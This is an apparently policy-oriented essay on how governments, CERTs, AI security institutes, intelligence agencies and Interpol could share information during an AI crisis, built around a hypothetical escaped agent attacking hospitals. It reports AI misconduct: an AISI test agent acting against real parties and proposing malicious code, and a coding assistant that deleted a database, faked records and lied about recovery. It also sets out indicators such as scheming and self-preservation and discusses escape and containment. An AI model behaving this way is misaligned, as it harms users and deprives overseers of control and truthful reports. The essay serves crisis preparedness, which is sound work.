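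That message belongs on a military line, because Treasury officials can't promise what a pilot will do in the next ten minutes. In such a case, the planned memorandum on crisis communication will matter more than the AI channel, provided it removes the existing military line's 48-hour notice period and lets commanders describe what their forces are doing without revealing why.

The civilian channel would still be useful afterwards. Officers could pass a short account, with the intelligence removed, to the AI officials, who would send it on as a near-miss warning. This requires someone in each defence ministry to know that the AI channel exists and whom to call there.

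The cargo ship incident would be a reasonable subject for the first message. CNN has already made it public, so Washington would reveal little by explaining which checks failed. Officials on both sides could also practise on a case that doesn't need an urgent reply while aircraft are in the air.

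## Exchanges between technical experts

After two governments make contact, someone still has to work out how to stop the AI system. In the hospital case, A's president can assure B's president that nobody ordered the break-in, but the doctors won't get their records back until engineers find out how the agent got in. The evidence is split among three countries, so the engineers need to talk directly to each other to compare it.

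### What specialists can settle

B needs to know which model is behind the attack. The hospitals' logs probably won't show this, because many products use the same few models, but the developer can compare the timestamps in those logs with its own.

Hugging Face and OpenAI compared evidence in a similar way after the break-in of July 2026. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside OpenAI, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them, and the two teams realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

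Specialists can also find out how an agent is spreading. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, and running them takes powerful chips. If C's engineers find a small rented server that constantly exchanges data with the company in A, the agent is probably still running on the company's computers. They would also have to check for large transfers to other machines before ruling out a copy of the weights.

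The hosting firm can then list every server rented by the same customer or with the same payment card, so that C can disconnect them all at once. If a minister just asked C to "stop the attack", C might switch off only one server.

Checking whether a fix works is hard because an agent doesn't do the same thing every time. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). If every run carried the same independent risk, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in *n* runs would be (112/122)ⁿ, which is about 43 per cent for ten runs and only falls below 5 per cent at 36. B's engineers should therefore be wary of a fix that has been tested in only two runs, even if it stopped the agent both times.

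### What a technical message should contain

A useful message gives the recipient something to search for and something to do. In the hospital case, A's message on day four might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Times, with the time zone | First break-in at 02:14 UTC on day 0 |
| Traces to search for | Three server addresses in C and the fingerprints of two files |
| Way in | The name and version of the hospitals' remote-access program |
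| Model | The company's test agent, confirmed from its logs |
| Spread | Still uses the company's computers; nobody knows whether it has copied the weights |
| What helps | Install the program's latest update and change all passwords |
| What to avoid | Don't wipe the machines before copying their contents |
| Request | C should disconnect all three servers at 18:00 UTC |
| Onward sharing | B and C may pass it to hospitals and hosting firms |
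| Next contact | A named engineer's number, and an update in four hours |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. B's engineers can search for a file with the same code even if A never sends them the file itself.

A should mark what its engineers only suspect, as it would on a hotline. If A presents a guess about the weights as a fact, C may switch off the wrong machines and destroy evidence. B's CERT could send a shorter message on day one with only the times and server addresses.

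### How cybersecurity teams share warnings

National computer emergency response teams (CERTs) already share evidence of cyberattacks across borders. When one country's CERT traces an attack to an address in another country, it sends the evidence to that country's CERT, which finds the hosting firm and asks it to act. Often the CERT can only ask, because many CERTs have no power to give companies orders. The two teams normally don't need a minister's approval to talk to each other.

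Many of the teams know each other through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which dates from 1990 and connects hundreds of teams from governments, companies and universities in more than 100 countries. Existing members vouch for new ones. An engineer who receives an alarming message can look up the sender, and may well have met them at a conference.

FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit how widely recipients may share information. Red information is only for the people in the conversation. Recipients may share amber information with people who need it in their own organisation and among its clients, while "amber+strict" keeps it inside the organisation. Green allows sharing within the wider security community but not in public, and clear allows sharing with anyone. The labels work because teams that ignore them soon stop receiving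 useful information. They have no legal force by themselves, and governments handle classified intelligence under separate, much stricter rules.

The United Nations (UN) opened a global directory of contact points for cyber incidents in May 2024. Each participating state can name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and the UN sends test messages to check that somebody answers. The directory is most useful to a government that has no personal contacts in the other country, but it is voluntary, and a listing doesn't oblige anyone to help. Under a set of norms from 2015, states should not attack each other's CERTs and should respond to requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack. They aren't binding either, but B's engineers could cite them when they write to C.

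Politics still affects these networks. A technical channel may stay open when diplomats stop talking, but sanctions can close it. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry began encrypting computers around the world and demanding payment in bitcoin. It spread by itself from machine to machine and infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, as Wilkinson and colleagues recount in their case study. In Britain, it hit over a third of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals, and doctors cancelled appointments and operations. The attack cost the NHS £92 million and the world around $8 billion.

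WannaCry used a hole in Windows that the US National Security Agency had already found and built a tool to exploit. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations, including much of the NHS, hadn't installed it.

Private researchers worked out how to stop the attack. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old in England, got a copy of the program from a fellow researcher and noticed that it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He bought the address for about ten dollars to measure how far the infection had spread, as he often did with such addresses. He didn't know that the program was written to stop if the address answered. Other researchers confirmed the effect that evening, and new infections fell sharply.

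Network administrators had to hear the news quickly because they normally block any address that malicious software contacts. Blocking this one would have let the program continue, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to leave the address reachable. Other attackers spent the following days trying to take it offline, and Hutchins and his colleagues had to keep it running.

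Microsoft issued an emergency fix even for versions of Windows it no longer supported. The NCSC, which was less than a year old, coordinated the British response with private companies. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the NCSC's technical reputation and describe the exchange of information as informal but effective. But the experts kept each other informed much better than they did hospital managers. Some trusts shut down healthy systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

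Governments took far longer to settle who was responsible. The United States and several allies publicly blamed North Korea that December, seven months after Hutchins bought the address. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyber crises, but the attack produced few new international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this was because no institution had authority over the problem and no mechanism was ready to use.

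WannaCry supports the case for letting experts talk before governments have agreed on blame, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop an AI agent as easily. Every copy of WannaCry contained the same instructions, so one discovery worked everywhere. An AI agent may change its approach when blocked, and responders in ten countries could each face slightly different behaviour. They couldn't count on a single cheap fix and would have to keep exchanging findings for as long as the attack lasted.

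### The network of AI security institutes

AI's nearest equivalent to FIRST is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI. It took its current name in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, as the British government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

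The new name is accurate, since members develop ways to test AI models and try them out together. In one joint exercise on AI agents, Singapore led tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The participants were more interested in problems with the testing than in the models' scores. The exercise therefore mainly improved their understanding of testing methods, and it did not show which model is safe.

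In July 2026 members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing what to measure, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full abilities, and keeping proper logs. All of this would help in a crisis. Two institutes that test a fix in the same way can combine their results, which matters when they need dozens of runs. But the guidance is for organisations that evaluate models, and it doesn't cover whom to contact when a model escapes.

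Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal crisis mandates and the money to carry them out. They think the institutes have access that other public bodies lack, through their agreements with AI companies. That access is less secure than it looks. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI might not get to test the two companies' latest models. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that it had since tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for routine tests could struggle to get that company's logs during an emergency that embarrasses the company.

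Members also have different aims. The American institute intends to use the network both for good measurement and to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses it. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute, but Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that the government has not yet settled what happens when the institute's researchers discover a serious risk.

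China is not a member, so if C were China, A's institute would have no contacts there from joint tests. China's national CERT belongs to FIRST, so the older cybersecurity route would probably work better, although the CERT's staff might know little about AI agents.

Other agreements don't fill this gap. *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that participants in AI talks in Paris backed faster sharing of serious incident alerts. Signatories of the Paris Call of November 2026 promised to share such alerts, and the companies among them also promised shutdown mechanisms. The call sets no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

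### When an institute had an incident of its own

An incident during AISI's tests offers some evidence of how an institute behaves under pressure. On the morning of 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff found that an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all tests and isolated the machines. A human reviewer had already rejected the code, and AISI found no sign of real harm.

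AISI then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. It briefed the NCSC the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI may also have told its American counterpart, though the evidence for this is a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). If the summary is right, this is a rare example of two institutes discussing a live incident.

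The quick containment is impressive, but the agents had been acting since 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. The case was also unusually easy to investigate because AISI owned the machines, had every log and could end the tests without asking anyone. In the hospital case, a company in A and a hosting firm in C would hold those powers.

### Scientists who meet unofficially

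The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China, the United States and other countries since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called on governments to agree on emergency preparedness, including incident reporting. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the dialogues as evidence that experts can reach consensus despite national differences.

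Meetings between American and Chinese scientists would contribute little during the first day of a crisis. The scientists don't have the company's logs, can't order a server shut down and may break secrecy laws if they discuss what they know. They could still help a government decide whom to believe. If officials in Beijing doubt an American explanation, a Chinese scientist who has argued with the American experts for years can tell them whether it makes technical sense. The meetings also give both countries some shared ideas about which AI behaviour is dangerous. Neither government has published anything similar for its new incident channel.

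### Rapid-response teams

Wilkinson and colleagues propose teams of specialists who would work across borders during an AI crisis, much as the World Health Organization brings medical experts together during outbreaks. The teams would diagnose the threat, give advice and help contain it. They suggest basing these teams in the network of institutes and starting with allies that already share intelligence, such as the G7 countries or members of the Five Eyes alliance.

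The proposal would suit country B if it had allies but few AI experts of its own. A team could join B's CERT by video within hours. It would still need permission to read hospital data and the company's cooperation to study the agent, so governments would have to sign agreements covering both in advance. A team of allies also couldn't inspect servers in C if C were a rival, so the proposal adds expertise where cooperation is already easiest.

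*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, identifies problems that any such team would face. Governments have no common framework for recognising a loss of control, and detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Containment may also fail if an AI system has gained significant resources before anyone notices. The report recommends agreed criteria for detection, better tracking of computing resources, and closer coordination among developers, security institutes and government departments. Shared criteria seem the most urgent, because without them a team could spend its first hours arguing about whether the incident called for its involvement.

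Gruetzemacher sets out what responders might do at three levels of severity:

| Class | AI system works against the responders | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches; human checks |
| 1 | Shutting down networks; cutting off computing power; coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; dividing national networks |
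| 2 | Shutting down power and industry, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

Gruetzemacher's framework introduces international coordination at class 1 for hostile systems and at class 2 for accidents. That is too late for the hospital case, where isolating three rented servers is a class 0 measure but A can't do it without C. The framework is designed for catastrophes rather than smaller incidents, but the best time to stop a large escape is while it is still small, and the servers may already be abroad by then.

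The framework also leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, although Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containing a system abroad requires either coordinating with another country or violating its sovereignty. Technical exchanges would have to supply much of what is missing. For example, an adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices, so responders in every affected country would need to compare what their searches found before anyone restored the networks.

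### Details that help responders and rivals

A detailed technical message can itself cause harm. If A explains exactly how its agent entered the hospitals, B can fix the vulnerability, but a criminal who obtains the message can attack hospitals that haven't fixed it. A rival government can also learn how capable A's unreleased model is. A vague message avoids both risks but may leave B's doctors without their records for another week.

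Evaluators face a similar problem. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about the purpose and methods of a test, according to AISI's summary of its paper. It would withhold sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. The same approach can work for incidents:

| Who may have it | Example | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | The addresses of the servers attacking the hospitals, and the software update that keeps the agent out | Any hospital may need them, and they reveal little about how the model works |
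| Allies only | How the agent escaped the company's test environment, until other developers have fixed the same weakness | Allied institutes can check the developers in their own countries; a rival or criminal could reuse the method |
| Nobody outside the developer | The model weights, or a complete attack program the agent wrote | Responders can usually manage without them, and nobody can recall a leaked copy |

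The middle category is the hardest to handle. It is safer for A to send each recipient what it needs for its own task than to send all allies everything and all rivals nothing. C, which may be a rival, needs only the server addresses. B needs to know the way into its hospitals' systems, and another AI company needs to know about the escape. A then has to prepare three messages, which takes time it may not have.

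Information can move to a less restricted category later, when the urgent danger has usually passed. AISI published its technical report within weeks of its incident, including the exact instructions it had given the agents. Schneier used those instructions to argue that the agents had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them, which outsiders couldn't have judged from a summary. Fortune (2026) described pressure on OpenAI to share what it had learned from the Hugging Face break-in. Developers can use such reports to avoid the same mistake.

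Publishing a patch is also risky, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released its patch, infecting computers that hadn't installed it. B might therefore want its hospitals to update their systems a day before the public announcement.

Keeping a weakness secret can also cause harm. The National Security Agency kept its tool for exploiting a Windows flaw in the most restricted category, but the tool leaked anyway. Microsoft could have fixed the flaw years earlier if the agency had reported it immediately. Officials deciding whether to keep an AI weakness secret should consider how many hospitals would still be vulnerable if someone else found it.

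Responders can sometimes compare evidence without handing it over. Suppose two teams each have a list of stolen digital keys that they don't want to reveal. They can calculate a fingerprint (hash) of each key and exchange only the fingerprints. A match would show that they are investigating the same intruder. This works for long random keys because nobody can realistically work back from the fingerprint to the key. It doesn't work for ordinary server addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of the older kind (IPv4) and a computer can calculate all their fingerprints and look for a match.

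## Intelligence sharing with allies and rivals

Engineers can work out which AI model carried out a cyberattack on hospitals, but their logs rarely show whether a government ordered it, which an intercepted phone call might reveal. Intelligence agencies collect such evidence in secret by intercepting messages, hacking computers, buying satellite images and recruiting informants. Intelligence sharing means giving some of this evidence, or conclusions drawn from it, to another government.

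Intelligence sharing differs from technical exchanges between engineers mainly in that the sender usually can't explain where the evidence came from. A target who learns that someone is listening will change phones, and an informant who is exposed may be killed. Engineers can usually explain their sources when they take part in what the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI developers, calls "information sharing", the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society.

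### Originator control

Under a rule called originator control, an agency that receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the agency that supplied it. Suppose country D, an ally of A, overhears officials in C discussing the rented servers, and tells A. A may not tell B until D agrees, even though B's hospitals are under attack.

Agencies reduce this delay with a tearline. The analyst writes the full report above the line and a version that omits the sources below it, and recipients may share the lower part more widely. In the hospital case, the upper part might describe the intercepted call, and the lower part might give only three server addresses and advice to block them.

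An ally that receives only the tearline, the part of an intelligence report cleared for wider sharing, has to take it on trust. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Germany's foreign intelligence service gave American agencies the reports of an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, but did not let them question him properly. American officials used his fabricated account of mobile biological weapons laboratories to argue for the war. AI creates new ways to make this kind of mistake. The chatbot error that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship could have reached an ally in a confidently worded tearline that didn't mention a chatbot.

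### The Five Eyes, the EU and NATO

The closest intelligence partnership is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of British and American codebreaking in the Second World War. The two countries signed an agreement in March 1946, and the other three joined over the next ten years. The agreement, which stayed secret until 2010, made sharing the default for intercepted communications, and a partner could withhold something only with the other's consent. The five also divide up the work of intercepting communications around the world and post staff in each other's agencies, so an analyst with a question can often ask a partner's representative in the same building.

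Their cybersecurity agencies also exchange intelligence about threats and issue joint guidance for companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy. These agencies would probably be the first to hear of an AI agent in a hospital network.

| | Five Eyes | European Union | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| What they share | Raw intercepts as well as finished reports | Mostly finished assessments | Mostly finished assessments, plus data from NATO's own surveillance aircraft |
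| Default | Share unless there is a reason not to | Each national agency decides what to contribute | Each national agency decides what to contribute |
| Likely use in an AI crisis | Finding out who is responsible | Agreeing on sanctions or a joint statement | Deciding whether an attack concerns the alliance's defence |

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and its intelligence centre in Brussels has no spies of its own. An agency that shares a secret with the EU or NATO must assume officials in dozens of capitals may read it. Agencies therefore tend to keep their best material for a few trusted partners.

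Even members of the Five Eyes sometimes withhold intelligence from each other. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered American strikes on them illegal. American officials disputed the report. In an AI crisis, D could likewise withhold intelligence from A if it suspected that A would use it to attack the data centre in C.

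### What secret sources could add

Intelligence is most useful for questions that no one can answer from company logs. But each piece of intelligence has innocent explanations, so an agency would rarely want to raise the alarm over just one.

| Question | Possible clue | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Has someone stolen model weights? | A foreign laboratory's staff discuss files from a rival developer | They are discussing a model that the rival published |
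| Who is using all this computing power? | A shell company rents thousands of chips and hides its customer | A company wants to keep a new product secret |
| Is a state involved? | Officials give instructions to the hackers | The officials are running their own investigation of the hackers |
| Is a government hiding an incident? | A laboratory shuts down overnight and ministers hold emergency meetings | A power failure or an exercise |

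Intelligence agencies can detect people's activity more easily than a program's. An escaped AI agent on three rented servers looks like any other customer, but government officials who discover it will start making phone calls, which agencies may intercept. Intelligence can also clear a suspect. If D hears officials in C asking each other who is running the servers, that is good evidence that C didn't order the attack, and sharing it could stop B from retaliating against C.

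In June 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models were catching up with the best American ones faster than intelligence agencies had expected. An agency that misjudges how good a rival's models are may also misjudge what a stolen or escaped model can do.

### Warning signs of a loss of control

Military analysts have long kept lists of signs that an attack is coming, such as troops moving towards a border. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They distinguish an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators:

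- **Scheming:** the system secretly pursues goals of its own while appearing to follow instructions.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable users or its human operators.
- **Deception:** it systematically misleads people, including by leaving things out.
- **Self-preservation:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** it obtains computers, permissions or data beyond what its operators have allowed.
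- **Goal misgeneralisation:** it pursues an unintended goal that looked right in training but causes harm in a new situation.
- **Drift:** its behaviour gradually departs from its safety guidelines.

At level 0 on the think tank's scale of warning levels, nobody has seen any of these signs. At level 1 they appear only in research, at level 2 in isolated incidents in real use, and at level 3 in a consistent pattern. Level 4 means widespread incidents and measurable harm, and level 5 means that controls have failed and cannot be restored by ordinary means. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors take no position on the current level.

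An example from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues shows how hard the scale would be to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and falsely told the operator that the data could not be restored. The researchers count this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case has several marks of level 4, since it combines three indicators with concealment and measurable harm, but an isolated incident in real use belongs at level 2. Two allied agencies could therefore send each other very different warnings about the same event.

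The indicators also describe model behaviour, which the developer is usually best placed to see. In the hospital case, the company would recognise the rented servers as unauthorised resource acquisition once it found them. Foreign agencies would still need a separate list of signs of stolen weights and state involvement, more like those in the table above.

*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes an AI crisis simulation that IST ran in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played American agencies, including the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments such as China's. They began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a hint that China might have built artificial general intelligence,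 AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

The teams struggled to verify the intelligence and to choose a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and doubted that anyone could write one that covered them all. The think tank's account does not record what the teams decided or whether better intelligence would have changed it, so it is weak evidence about how governments would perform. But the scenario was realistic in an important way, because once players suspect a rival, they have to reconsider every earlier report, including the ones that pointed to an accident.

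### The American duty to warn

American agencies have a rule for warning outsiders, including enemies, about some dangers. The United States put more emphasis on such warnings after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, killing mostly Kenyans, according to a Newsday explainer (2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) made the practice a formal policy in July 2015.

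ODNI's *Duty to Warn* applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. The agency must warn the intended victim, whatever their nationality, or whoever is responsible for protecting them. One senior officer confirms that the information is good enough for a meaningful warning, and a different one decides whether to waive the duty. An agency can stay silent if the victim already knows, if the victim is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or if a warning would unduly endanger its sources or those of a foreign partner. If officials are unsure whether a threat is serious enough, they should warn unless one of these exceptions applies.

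The warning should include a tearline where possible, and the agency can deliver it anonymously if it has no other way to protect its sources. If the information came from another American agency, that agency decides what to do. But when there is no time to ask, the agency holding the information may warn the victim first and report doing so within five days. An AI crisis would need a similar emergency exception. However, the American exception governs dealings between American agencies, and an ally might not accept it as an excuse for revealing the ally's secrets.

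### The warnings to Iran and Russia

The United States warned two adversaries, Iran in late 2023 and Russia in March 2024, about attacks by the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. It warned Iran privately, although the two countries have no diplomatic relations. Newsday (2024) reported that an American official confirmed the warning anonymously. *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (Iran International, 2024) reports that the warning reached Tehran more than a week before the attack in the city of Kerman, and *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (Jhaveri, Ganzeveld and colleagues, 2024) reports that it included the location.

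The United States named Crocus City Hall, a concert venue outside Moscow, in its warning to Russia, according to a *Washington Post* story that the Sun Journal also carried. American officials expected an attack within days, as The New York Times' *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack* notes, but the gunmen came more than two weeks later.

| | Kerman | Crocus City Hall |
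|---|---|---|
| Warning | More than a week before the attack | 6 March 2024 |
| Attack | 3 January 2024 | 22 March 2024 |
| Deaths | At least 95 | 144 |
| Recipient's response | Iranian sources denied that any warning had come | Putin spoke of "outright blackmail" three days before the attack; his foreign intelligence chief later called the information "too general" |

Russia acted on at least some of the information. The warning also mentioned a planned attack on a synagogue, and the next day Russia's security service announced that it had stopped one in Moscow. A teenager who worked in the concert hall's cloakroom said staff had received instructions and security checks had become stricter. Some American officials think the Russians relaxed when nothing happened in the following days. If so, a second message saying that the threat had not passed might have helped more than extra detail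 in the first.

The warnings also added to existing suspicion of the United States. An Iranian security official claimed that any American warning would have been meant to shield the United States from Iran's response. A social media post cited the American embassy's public alert in Moscow as proof that Washington was behind the massacre. Asiedu and Jacobson (2024) rejected that claim as false in *US warning Russia about a terror attack doesn’t mean the US ordered*. A warning about an AI agent would invite the same accusation, which would be more plausible if the agent came from the sender's own country.

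These two cases probably make such warnings look less useful than they are, because failed warnings get the most attention. Putin publicly thanked the United States for information that helped Russia stop attacks in St Petersburg in 2017 and 2019. Warnings can also fail for reasons other than the recipient's hostility. In 2011 Russia told American officials that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who lived in the United States, followed extremist groups. They investigated him and concluded that he was not a threat. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, and a government review found that officials had not followed up the warning adequately.

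### How far the comparison with AI holds

It is doubtful whether the duty to warn covers AI incidents. *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015), published on the national security blog emptywheel a month after Director of National Intelligence Clapper signed the directive, raised a similar question about cyberattacks. The directive covers threats "directed at" people or institutions, and it defines killing as deliberate. It would probably apply if terrorists used AI to attack a hospital and kill its patients. It fits an escaped AI agent much less well, because the agent may endanger patients without anyone having aimed it at them. The theft of model weights would almost certainly fall outside the directive until somebody used them to threaten a particular target.

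Warning other countries about an AI agent would also be politically harder than warning them about the Islamic State. The United States could warn Iran and Russia about the group without admitting any fault, because it was an enemy of all three. A warning about an American company's agent would include an embarrassing admission, and warning China about a Chinese company's agent would reveal that American spies were watching the company.

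In other ways an AI warning should be easier to act on. Russian police could not guard every concert for weeks, but C's engineers can check three server addresses in an afternoon and see whether the machines are attacking hospitals, without having to trust A's motives. The comparison is therefore more encouraging for warnings that the recipient can test than for vague ones, such as a warning that a rival's laboratory may be losing control of a model.

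### Agreeing on who is responsible

Governments sometimes jointly announce who carried out an attack, which makes the accusation harder to dismiss as one country's grudge. To reach this joint attribution, partners combine different kinds of evidence. In the hospital case, B would have the damaged machines, A the company's logs and D the intercepted call. Each government then forms its own judgement, usually stating how confident it is, and ministers decide whether to accuse anyone publicly.

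Combining evidence works only if the pieces are independent. Suppose the partners start with odds of 1 to 4 that C's government ordered the break-in. Two agencies then each report something that is four times as likely if C ordered it as if it didn't. With independent reports the odds become

1/4 × 4 × 4 = 4,

or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80 per cent. If both agencies got the story from the same informant, the second report adds nothing, and the probability is only 50 per cent. Originator control makes this error easy, since each agency hides its source from the others. The partners could ask one trusted officer to check whether two reports have the same origin, without telling anyone what it is.

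Publishing the evidence is risky. If D releases the intercepted call, C will learn which phone line is unsafe, and D will hear nothing more on it. Even a leak can damage a partnership. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and tipped off the Americans, and that the Dutch were angry when American officials told the press about an ally's help. Governments can still accept these risks. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States declassified intelligence about the invasion plans, which rallied its allies but did not stop the invasion.

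Partners may also agree on the facts but disagree about the wording. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world. The EU referred more cautiously to malicious activity from Chinese territory, and NATO acknowledged statements by some of its members. China called the accusation a fabrication and accused the United States of hacking.

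No court automatically settles such a dispute. The accusers can impose sanctions, publish more evidence and compromise their sources, or show some of it privately to governments that are still undecided. The accused state also loses little by denying responsibility, because outsiders can't see the secret evidence. Denial would be even easier after an AI incident, because the accusers would have to show which model carried out the attack, who was running it and whether it was following its operator's instructions. The accused state could accept the first two points and still insist that the model had escaped.

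As with WannaCry, engineers can stop the attack long before governments agree on who was responsible. B can therefore wait to make a public accusation until the partners have ruled out an accident, and asking C privately may help them do so.

### What allied agencies have announced about AI

In May 2025 American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. A year later the United States and its allies issued guidance on the security of AI agents (Edwards, *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, 2026). On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (US National Security Agency, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

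The statement advises business leaders to take measures such as updating software faster and replacing old systems. It may rest on secret evidence, but it names no model, country or incident, so a hospital manager could not learn from it which attack to expect.

Ministers from the five countries discussed AI in Sydney that August. According to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), they considered which characteristics of an AI model might call for more government scrutiny and shared lessons from their national crisis exercises. They did not announce a channel for AI incidents.

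The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, promises better information sharing on AI security, including "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The two governments thus plan to use existing secret channels for AI, at least with each other. They haven't said publicly which events they would report or how quickly.

No intelligence-sharing arrangement specifically for AI incidents appears to be public. One could exist in secret, as the Five Eyes agreement did for decades, but it would be little help to officials in AI security institutes or health ministries who didn't know about it.

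### Countries outside the circle

The main objection to relying on closed alliances is that an AI crisis may do the most harm to countries that don't belong to one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that deceptive AI behaviour could go unnoticed for long periods in countries with armed conflict or weak oversight. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that most developing countries have no advanced AI of their own and depend on the United States or China for it. Intelligence agencies also usually expect something in return for what they share, and these countries have little secret information to offer.

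Wealthy allies can be left out too. In June 2026 the US State Department put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced model, according to The American Conservative. The same month, President Emmanuel Macron of France urged the United States to share its best AI, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate*. France belongs to the EU and NATO but not to the Five Eyes.

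Admitting more members to the Five Eyes would not solve much. Agencies share their best secrets with the group partly because it is small, and they would probably start holding material back if thirty more governments could read it. The newcomers would then belong to an alliance much like NATO, and its reports would contain less than Five Eyes reports do now.

Improving what the alliances tell outsiders would be more useful. The warning to Iran shows that even a rival can receive secret information about a threat to its people. The United States could extend its duty to warn to dangerous AI incidents, whether or not anyone intended the harm, and its allies could adopt similar rules. Agencies could still withhold warnings to protect a source, and foreign officials would still decide what B needed to know. But if D's analysts noticed the three servers on day two, B's CERT would receive a tearline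 with the addresses two days before the company in A discovered its own agent.

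## What Interpol can and cannot do in an AI crisis

In the hospital case, an AI agent attacks country B from rented servers in country C, where B's police have no authority. B needs police in C to seize the servers, and Interpol can put the two forces in touch. Its 196 member countries (INTERPOL, 2026) include the United States, China, Russia and Iran, as well as many countries that belong to no intelligence alliance and have no AI security institute.

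Interpol's staff can't arrest anyone, search a building or order a company to hand over data. National police do these things under their own laws. A resolution by INTERPOL (2025) quotes the constitution's article on cooperation, which expects members to do only what is "compatible with the legislation of their countries". Neal Jetton, Interpol's cybercrime director, said in The Cipher Brief's *Q&A* that his staff can connect an investigator with another country or a company but can't compel either to help.

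### Bureaus, messages and alerts

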